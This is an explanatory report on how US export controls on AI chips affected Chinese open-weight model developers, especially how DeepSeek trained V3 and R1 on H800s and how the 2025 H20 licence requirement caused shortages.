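# How US chip export controls have affected Chinese developers of open-weight AI models

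## What the controls restrict and why model developers need the chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run large AI models. The US government cites military and surveillance concerns, but the restrictions apply to the whole country, so they also affect commercial software companies. Some of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

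Five of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, sells consumer apps as well as models. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

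### Three uses of compute

Compute is the amount of calculation a developer can do, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A chip's memory bandwidth (how fast it can read its own memory) and interconnect bandwidth (how fast it can pass data to other chips) determine how much of the chip's arithmetic speed a developer can use. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving depend on these properties to different degrees.

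Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. It depends mainly on arithmetic speed. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, 10,000 chips would finish in 12 days and 2,000 would finish in 61.

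Developers split the work among the chips, so the chips also have to exchange results at every step. At 16-bit precision, the same model produces about 140 gigabytes of corrections per step. Sending them once takes about 0.16 seconds over a link that carries 900 gigabytes a second, and 0.35 seconds at 400 gigabytes a second. These speeds are for links inside a server, and the network between servers is slower. Engineers can overlap much of the transfer with arithmetic, but expensive chips sit idle during the rest.

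Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from memory again. At 8-bit precision, the 70-billion-parameter model occupies 70 gigabytes. According to Nvidia's datasheet, an H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes 21 milliseconds, and a single conversation on one chip cannot exceed about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so memory speed sets this limit.

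Providers avoid much of this waste by batching, which lets one pass through the parameters serve many users. This works until arithmetic speed becomes the limit again or the stored records of users' conversations fill the memory. Arithmetic speed is also the limit when the chip processes a user's prompt, because it can process all the prompt's tokens together. The imbalance between arithmetic and memory has grown with each generation of hardware. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth and capacity took more than three years to double.

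Reinforcement learning (RL) combines training and serving. The model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and further training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Generating the attempts is the same work as serving, and memory bandwidth usually limits it. On long reasoning problems, an attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens; at 48 tokens a second, 30,000 tokens take more than ten minutes. Adjusting the model is training, which requires a lot of arithmetic and fast links between chips. The developer must also keep copying the updated parameters to the chips that generate the next attempts, which puts more load on the links.

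### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, rates chips chiefly by total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) define it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition, the step that neural networks repeat most. The bit length is that of the larger number being multiplied. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already count them that way, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet speed by the bit length alone.

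Nvidia advertises a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip work when at least two of every four numbers are zero. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long. When a chip's results differ between precisions, BIS uses the highest.

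TPP does not include memory bandwidth. This omission has greatly affected which chips Nvidia could sell in China and what they were useful for.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required a licence to send China any chip in a new "advanced computing" category, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial, which in practice amounted to a ban. The rule also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips, which limits the substitutes Chinese factories can supply.

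The new category covered only chips that reached two thresholds. The first was a TPP of 4,800, although BIS did not yet use the term TPP. The law firm ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the second as a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second or more to and from the chip, effective 21 October. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both, so the company introduced the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe these as basically identical to the originals apart from slower links and, in the H800, reduced performance on the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing. Neither change reduced performance on the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training. Once the H800 was on sale, Chinese developers could legally buy a chip with the full TPP of an H100, but their engineers had to work around the slower links.

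BIS closed this gap in October 2023, after concluding that chips outside the first rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The revised rule dropped the interconnect test, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies as the parameter Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. A TPP of 4,800 alone was now enough to bring a chip under the ban, which therefore covered the A800 and H800.

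The 2023 rule also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could combine several small chips, each under the TPP ceiling, to match the power of one large chip. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. Below these licence thresholds, a second tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter can notify BIS and ship these chips if the government raises no objection.

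Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just below these thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,370, and its performance density is 2.9, based on the commonly quoted die size of about 814 square millimetres.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Status for sale to China |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | Barred since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | Made to comply with the 2022 rule; barred by the 2023 rule |
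| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 | Barred since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 400 | Made to comply with the 2022 rule; barred by the 2023 rule |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 4.0 | 900 | Made to comply with the 2023 rule; licensing changed from 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 900 | Over the 2023 threshold; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The H100's figures come from Nvidia's datasheet for the version with the fastest links. The TPP values for the H20 and H200 agree with the ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated between those chips and Nvidia's best. The remaining figures are commonly quoted specifications, which are less authoritative. Those for the A100 and A800 describe the 80-gigabyte versions.

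How the H20 compares with the H100 depends on the measure. It does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but reads its memory roughly a fifth faster. To match the pretraining run above, which took 10,000 H100s 12 days, a developer would need about 67,000 H20s for the same period, even if the larger cluster ran just as efficiently. But in a single conversation, an H20 could generate about 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for an H100. The H20 is slower at processing long prompts. At peak speed, it would take 4.7 seconds to process 10,000 tokens of input to the same model, compared with 0.7 seconds for an H100. Analysts often count different chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. A count based on arithmetic reflects the H20's weakness in pretraining but understates how useful it is for generating text.

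Chinese companies had also been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send controlled chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, even if the office receiving them is elsewhere. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore. The rule did not cover renting time on chips owned by a foreign company, and in 2023 BIS only asked for comments on how it might regulate that.

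### The AI Diffusion Rule and the widening gap

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have extended chip licensing worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. It would also have controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not weights that a developer had already published. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

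The Diffusion Rule and its end changed little for Chinese developers, because the license requirement for companies headquartered in China predated the rule and stayed in force after it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to clarify this for exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Later changes concerned the H20, overseas data centres and the H200. BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

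A fixed threshold becomes stricter as chips improve. If the best chips double in speed every 1.43 years, the gap between them and the threshold grows by a further factor of four in three years. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap between Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, and the H20 at 23.6 times in TPP and 5.16 times in TPP per dollar. The second figure matters more to a company that can buy as many H20s as it likes, because it can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, at about five times the price for the same total TPP. Both figures compare single chips and assume that the controls work as written and that no supplier outside American jurisdiction sells anything comparable. They therefore describe how strict the rule is, and a developer's actual supply may be better or worse.

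### When a shortage binds

Chip supply is a binding constraint on these companies if more or better chips would let them build better models, release them earlier or provide more service. Even strict export rules may make no difference to what a company releases in a given year if it has idle chips or is held back by a shortage of data, engineers or money instead.

A chip shortage that constrains a developer is hard to see from outside because the developer can choose how to absorb it. A company that wants to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 chips but has only 2,000 can train for 61 days instead of 12. Or it can keep to 12 days and use a fifth of the compute. If it then shrinks the model and the training text in equal proportion, it can train a model of about 31 billion parameters on 4.5 trillion tokens. Outsiders can observe either choice, at least roughly, in release dates and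 published model sizes.

Cuts to experiments are hard to see in the released model. Before a large run, researchers test designs, data mixtures and training methods in many small runs, most of which fail. A company that cancels half of these tests to protect its main run will still release a model of normal size on the expected date. The model will be somewhat worse than it could have been, and perhaps nobody, including the company, will know by how much.

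The shortage can also affect users. A popular model needs chips for as long as people use it, which leaves fewer for training the next one. The developer can raise prices, cap usage, slow responses or turn customers away. Unlike closed developers, open-weight developers can also let other companies serve the published model on their own hardware, but much of the revenue then goes to those companies.

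A strong model released on time is weak evidence that its developer had plenty of chips. Clever engineering is weak evidence too, because a developer that finds a way to train with half the compute eases its shortage but could usually still use the other half. Better evidence is whether a company pays well above the normal price for chips, rents them in inconvenient locations, or leaves paying customers unserved.

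Even when a chip shortage clearly limits a developer, the export controls may not be the cause. Nvidia cannot always meet global demand, and the Chinese government has at times discouraged purchases of American chips that the US government allowed. Funding also limits developers, particularly start-ups. A company that could not have afforded 10,000 H100s in 2023 would have trained a smaller model whatever the export rules were.

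## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: training on the H800

DeepSeek trained its two best-known models on the H800, the chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, came out in December 2024. R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek made it by further training V3's base model to reason at length before answering. The company's engineers have published the number of chips, the running time and much of the design, so outsiders can check whether the figures are consistent. The total number of chips the company had is much harder to establish.

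### Fitting the model to slower links

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Each of these layers also has one expert that processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), also written by DeepSeek employees, puts V3's training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token.

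In return, the chips have to move more data. Even at 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H800. DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so each chip held four experts per layer. At each of these layers, a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back.

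The data travels between chips in the same machine over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and between machines over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. The H800's reduced NVLink speed is 400 gigabytes a second in total, or 200 each way, of which Zhao and colleagues could use about 160. Each chip's InfiniBand card carries 50 each way, or about 40 in practice. At these speeds, moving V3's data would have taken about as long as the calculations, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time.

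One response was to give up tensor parallelism, a common method in which several chips share each matrix multiplication and exchange partial results within every layer. Zhao and colleagues found it inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. Without it, each chip has to hold more data, so DeepSeek saved memory by storing some intermediate values in 8 bits and recalculating others when needed.

DeepSeek also limited each token to four machines. If sending one token to another machine takes time t, a token whose eight experts sit in eight other machines needs 8t. DeepSeek sends one copy to each machine, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips there, so the time depends on how many machines the token visits. The router adds up the token's two highest expert scores in each machine, keeps the four machines with the highest totals and picks the eight experts from those. This cuts the time to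 4t or less, but it sometimes rules out an expert that the router would otherwise have chosen.

Most of the remaining traffic travels while the chips are calculating. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, runs two batches of text on the same chips, one moving forward through the model to produce predictions and the other moving backward to produce corrections. It splits the work into short pieces so that a chip can calculate for one batch while the other's data is travelling. This requires each chip to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. Some waiting remains because the 16 stages depend on one another. Zhao and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of waiting in a 19.9-second training step.

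The traffic also takes up part of each chip. An H800 has 132 processor units, and during training 20 of them, or 15%, forwarded data and added up returning results instead of doing the model's arithmetic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls on chipmakers to build separate hardware for this job.

Finally, DeepSeek did most multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 handles at twice its 16-bit speed. This also halves the data sent to the experts for each token, although the results still come back in 16 bits. Using 8-bit numbers can reduce accuracy, because they cover a narrow range of values and the H800's multiplication circuits keep only about 14 bits when they add up products. In one test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and moved the running total to a 32-bit register after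 every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

### Which choices answer the export rule

The 2022 rule reduced only one property that matters for training, the speed of the links inside each machine, so avoiding tensor parallelism is the clearest response to it. Several of DeepSeek's other choices would have helped on an H100 too. Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic on any chip, and the H100 also runs 8-bit arithmetic at double speed, with the same low precision when adding up results. V3 also saves memory on any hardware by compressing its stored record of a conversation to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B.

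The cap on machines relieves the InfiniBand network, which is no faster in a standard H100 cluster, so it does not appear to be a response to the export rule. The 20 processor units did forwarding that this arrangement would also need on H100s. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek put eight fast InfiniBand cards in each machine to compensate for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's own H100 systems also have one card per chip, as An, Bi and colleagues noted in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper.

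Running communication and arithmetic at the same time is harder to classify. It helps on any large cluster, but more when links are slow. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes the custom communication code as a way to make up for the H800's limits. But DeepSeek's engineers had started working around slow links before the controls existed. An and colleagues describe a 2021 cluster of 10,000 A100s. To save money, the engineers chose the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot and gave each machine one network card, where Nvidia's own A100 server had nine. Each machine delivered about 83% of the Nvidia server's performance at 60% of the price. The engineers also wrote software that combined the A100s' results on each machine's CPUs while the A100s kept calculating.

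Nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how much the slower NVLink slowed V3's training, because the company has not published a comparable run on H100s. If the overlap worked as well as the engineers report, training lost little speed, and the main burden was the time they spent building it.

The limit on the number of chips probably mattered more. The InfiniBand network that DeepSeek designed for V3 could connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They do not name the policies, but the most likely explanation is the US ban on the H800 in October 2023, which cut off the supply of the chips used in the network. With eight times as many chips running at the same efficiency, DeepSeek could have finished the same run in a week instead of nearly eight, or used eight times as much compute in the same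 period. This is a rare case of a Chinese developer's engineers saying directly that rules limited the size of a training cluster.

### Checking the reported hours

DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, for 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token, applied to the parameters that V3 uses each time, gives the total arithmetic:

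6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The reported hours amount to 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations a second. That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion and 17% of its 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion. V3 used both precisions, so the fair comparison is with a peak between those two. The speed is credible for a large cluster but not extraordinary.

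Zhao and colleagues report a somewhat higher speed, between 385 and 432 trillion operations a second, depending on how one counts the work in the attention layers, where the model compares tokens with one another. The approximation leaves these comparisons out. With the engineers' own count of 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion, the reported hours imply 386 trillion operations a second, which almost matches the lower of their two measurements. All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement is not independent proof, but a false figure for the hours would have required false figures for speed and daily progress too.

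Epoch AI made a similar outside check in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* and judged the reported cost to be, if anything, high for a model of this design. It assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek later named, but correcting this makes the claim easier to believe, because a faster chip could have done the work at a lower share of its peak speed. There is no good reason to think DeepSeek needed a much larger secret cluster for this run.

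### What the $5.6 million leaves out

Teaching V3 to handle long texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and the training after that took 5,000, bringing the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek calculated its widely quoted cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Because DeepSeek runs most of its own data centres, the figure is an estimate of what the hours would have cost to rent, not what the company spent.

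The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. One such experiment was the larger of two tests of 8-bit training, in which DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. Zhao and colleagues put the computation for training DeepSeek-V2 at 155 billion operations per token, so the two runs together needed about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or 8% of V3's pretraining. At the speed of the V3 run, they would have taken some 220,000 chip-hours.

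The 5,000 GPU hours listed for V3's final training also leave out a related expense. In that stage, V3 learned from the outputs of an early R1-series model, and DeepSeek's cost table doesn't include the cost of making that model.

Research often takes more compute than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this pattern at companies that include OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek resembles them, the compute for its research and training together cost more than twice the $5.6 million for the final run. That total excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. This is consistent with the $5.6 million figure,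 because a company can use the same chips for many runs.

### The reinforcement learning behind R1

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. In each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and simple rules graded the results, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. The method then compared each attempt's score with the average for the same question:

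advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Older methods usually train a second large model to predict the scores, and omitting it saves memory and compute on any chip. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then trained R1 itself with worked examples and further reinforcement learning, partly to make its reasoning easier to read.

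The January 2025 version of the paper did not report how much compute this took. Patel and colleagues took the omission as a sign that DeepSeek had more chips than it wanted to admit. DeepSeek disclosed the figure in September 2025, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. Training took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1, each on 512 H800s. Preparing the worked examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

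This is only about 5% of the hours for V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that V3's cost is additional. The figure also leaves out trials that DeepSeek ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on its older A100s. Even so, the disclosure weakens Patel and colleagues' suspicion, since a run on 512 chips does not require a hidden stock. Their stronger argument was that reinforcement learning was still new and offered large gains for little compute. They expected rivals to take longer to catch up once the leading companies spent more on it. R1's low cost in early 2025 is therefore poor evidence about what later models needed.

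Most of the work in this kind of training is generating the attempts, and the network between machines limits how fast that can happen. Zhao and colleagues calculate the limit for a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each chip must move about 6 megabytes over its InfiniBand card for each layer, which takes 121 microseconds. With two overlapping batches and 61 layers, each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, so a single attempt can be generated at no more than about 67 tokens a second. R1-Zero's longest attempts, at 65,536 tokens, would take more than 16 minutes to generate.

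An H100 cluster with the same network has the same theoretical limit on text generation speed, so the H800's slower NVLink does not cause it. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips through much faster links, raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens a second, though Zhao and colleagues had not tested this and real systems fall well short of such limits. The GB200 is far above the export threshold, so the controls may have limited DeepSeek's text generation more by blocking access to the next generation of hardware than by reducing the H800's link speed.

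### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek's own papers report about 12,000 chips: the 10,000 A100s in its 2021 cluster, which predates the controls, and the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. The H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed the H800s used for R1 were delivered before the restrictions on them took effect.

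Outside estimates are much higher. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. They estimated that about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German news report on the estimate, lists the other 30,000 as H20s and describes the H100s as coming from the grey market. Patel and colleagues rejected a circulating claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online suggests that this claim arose from confusing the H100 with the whole Hopper generation.

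| Chip | Number | Evidence | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A100 | 10,000 | DeepSeek's engineers describe the cluster (An and colleagues) | 3,200 |
| H800 | 10,000 | DeepSeek reports using 2,048; the rest is an estimate | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Estimate only | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Estimate only; legal to buy at the time | 4,500 |

The last column uses TPP to convert the chip counts into H100-equivalents. The whole stock comes to about 27,700 H100-equivalents, which is less than half the number of chips. The Hopper chips alone come to about 24,500, so even if DeepSeek did have 50,000 of them, they had only about half the training power of 50,000 H100s.

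The count is weakly supported. Patel and colleagues say only that they believe it, and refer readers to their own Accelerator Model for details. Their numbers for each chip type are round, and they note that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. The H20s are the most plausible part of the count, because Nvidia had made over a million in the previous nine months and could sell them freely in China. The H100s are the most doubtful. Nvidia could not have sold them to DeepSeek without a licence, so DeepSeek would have had to get them through smuggling or another indirect route.

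The estimate of 10,000 H800s also fits poorly with the network that Zhao and colleagues describe, which was only about one-eighth full. A company with five times as many H800s as it used for V3 would presumably have wanted more of them in its main training cluster. But Patel and colleagues write that the chips were in several places, and DeepSeek needed some to serve users, so both accounts could be true. The safest conclusion is that DeepSeek had at least 12,000 chips and quite possibly several times that number.

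### Whether a cheap run means the controls failed

After R1's release, many commentators argued both that DeepSeek's efficiency proved the controls had failed and that advanced AI did not need huge numbers of American chips. Gregory Allen, a policy researcher at the think tank CSIS, testified to the US House of Representatives that aspects of the first claim had some merit but that the second was wrong.

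The first claim is right about one part of the 2022 rule. The limit on interconnect bandwidth was supposed to keep China from buying chips suited to training large models, and DeepSeek trained a very good one on chips that met the limit. BIS had reached the same view 14 months before V3 came out, when it dropped the interconnect test and barred the H800. V3 does not show whether the stricter 2023 rule failed, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to China under that rule. Assuming equal efficiency, the same run would have needed about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s to finish in the same time.

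V3's low cost is less surprising if training costs were already falling quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes his reasoning that by the end of 2024, a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should cost three to four times less to train. He judged V3 to be behind by a further factor of about two, so a cost eight times lower would be "on trend". In the essay it quotes, which forum users discussed in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he put the cost of 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million to $50 million, an eightfold reduction gives about $4 million to $6 million, close to DeepSeek's figure.

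Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, and he used the argument to call for tighter controls. The factor of two is also his own judgement. Without it, the trend would imply a cost of roughly $8 million to $17 million, and V3 would have cost as little as a third of the expected amount. That would be a real engineering achievement, but a company with more chips could use the same methods to train a better model.

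V3 also came out too early to show most of the effect of the controls. It was released little more than a year after the H800 ban, and DeepSeek could still use the A100s and H800s it had when the United States barred further sales. The harm from losing access to new chips grows as the old ones age, demand from users rises and American competitors move to faster hardware.

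## The H20 and H200: chips barred, allowed and seldom delivered

When the United States barred the H800 in October 2023, the H20 became the best AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China. Its slow arithmetic makes it poor for pretraining, but it has fast memory, which matters most when a model is generating text. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 and earned more than $12 billion from them, according to analysts' estimates in *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*, a March 2025 Reuters report published by The Edge Malaysia.

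### What the H20 does well

A dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, occupies 30 gigabytes if it has 30 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. Suppose one chip handles one request at a time and reads every parameter once per token. At its advertised speed of 4.0 terabytes a second, an H20 needs at least 7.5 milliseconds per token, so it can generate at most about 133 tokens a second. An H100, at its advertised 3.35 terabytes a second, can generate at most about 112.

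The H20 loses this lead when processing a long prompt, because arithmetic speed then limits performance. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 10,000-token prompt requires 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. At peak speed, that takes an H100 about 0.3 seconds and an H20 about 2.0 seconds, nearly seven times as long.

Commercial services handle many requests at once, and the better chip then depends on the length of the conversations. The H100 is better for short ones, because it reaches its arithmetic limit at about 295 simultaneous requests, compared with about 37 for the H20. Long conversations fill the memory first. If the model stores 100 kilobytes per token, somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3 does, a 10,000-token conversation occupies a gigabyte, which the chip has to reread for every new token. With the model loaded, an H100 has room for 50 such conversations and an H20 for 66. Neither chip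 has reached its arithmetic limit at that point, so the H20 is ahead again.

| Ceiling for the 30-billion-parameter model | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One request at a time (tokens/s) | 133 | 112 | 160 |
| Time to read a 10,000-token prompt (s) | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Many short conversations (total tokens/s) | 4,900 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| Many 10,000-token conversations (total tokens/s) | 2,750 | 2,090 | 3,780 |

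The last row uses commonly quoted memory sizes of 96 gigabytes for the H20, 80 for the H100 and 141 for the H200. All the figures are theoretical limits, and real systems fall well short of them.

The H20 is well suited to generating attempts in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, because the questions are short and the attempts are long. At the maximum speed for a single request, a 30,000-token attempt takes 3.8 minutes on an H20 and 4.5 on an H100. The next step, adjusting the model, is ordinary training, at which the H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100. A developer with both H20s and H800s would therefore do well to generate attempts on the H20s and train on the H800s. A developer with H200s would not need to split the work this way, because the H200 has the H100's arithmetic speed and faster memory than the H20.

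### The shortage and the licence requirement of 2025

Demand for H20s jumped after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Any company could run the model, which generates a lot of text as it reasons. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance increased their orders significantly, according to The Edge Malaysia.

By late March the chip was scarce. H3C, one of China's largest server makers, told clients in a notice seen by Reuters that its stock was nearly gone and that it expected new shipments by mid-April. It said it would give priority to long-standing customers with more profitable orders. A distributor told Reuters that suppliers had promised chips and then sold them to others at higher prices.

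The United States had not yet restricted the H20. H3C blamed geopolitical tension, and Reuters had reported in January that American officials were considering restrictions, so some buyers may have been stockpiling. But growing demand for DeepSeek's models would have strained the supply anyway.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send H20s to China. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia's filing, which TipRanks quotes, shows that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. TPP doesn't include either kind of bandwidth, so the government was now controlling the features that made the H20 useful.

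The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might put the chips in a supercomputer, a use that American rules had restricted since 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that this had already happened, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. By the think tank's own reading of the rules, Tencent had very likely broken them by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model, and DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke them too.

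Nvidia's accounts give the best measure of what Chinese buyers lost. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in the following quarter. At the 2024 average price of roughly $12,000 a chip, the $10.5 billion in lost sales equals about 870,000 H20s in less than four months. Measured by TPP, that is equivalent to about 130,000 H100s, but the loss in text generation was much larger than on this measure.

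Under the requirement, companies in China could keep using the million or so H20s from 2024 and the roughly 380,000 that Nvidia sold in early 2025. But they lost the ability to expand just as more people started using reasoning models.

### Whether the shortage delayed DeepSeek's R2

Journalists called the expected successor to R1 "R2", and two press accounts in 2025 linked the model's problems to chips. The Information, a technology news outlet, published the first on 26 June under the headline "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls". In its summary, the outlet claimed only that Chinese users might not adopt R2 as quickly and widely as R1 because Nvidia chips were scarce.

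According to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek's newest model delayed by GPU export restrictions* (2025), an account of the same story, most Chinese companies and agencies that used R1 ran it on H20s in the cloud. The H20 shortage was already limiting their use of R1. Staff told The Information they expected demand for a much better R2 to exceed what cloud providers could handle. This is plausible because the H20 was the main legal chip for running such models, and Nvidia could no longer deliver more.

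SiliconANGLE goes further and reports that DeepSeek could not improve R2 with the chips it had. The evidence for this is weaker. Two unnamed people said that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, was not yet satisfied with the model, but his dissatisfaction could have had many causes. The article also makes errors about DeepSeek's hardware. It gives the outside estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips as the size of the cluster that trained R1, while DeepSeek reports 512 H800s for R1's reinforcement learning. It also says Chinese companies could never buy H800s legally, but they could until October 2023.

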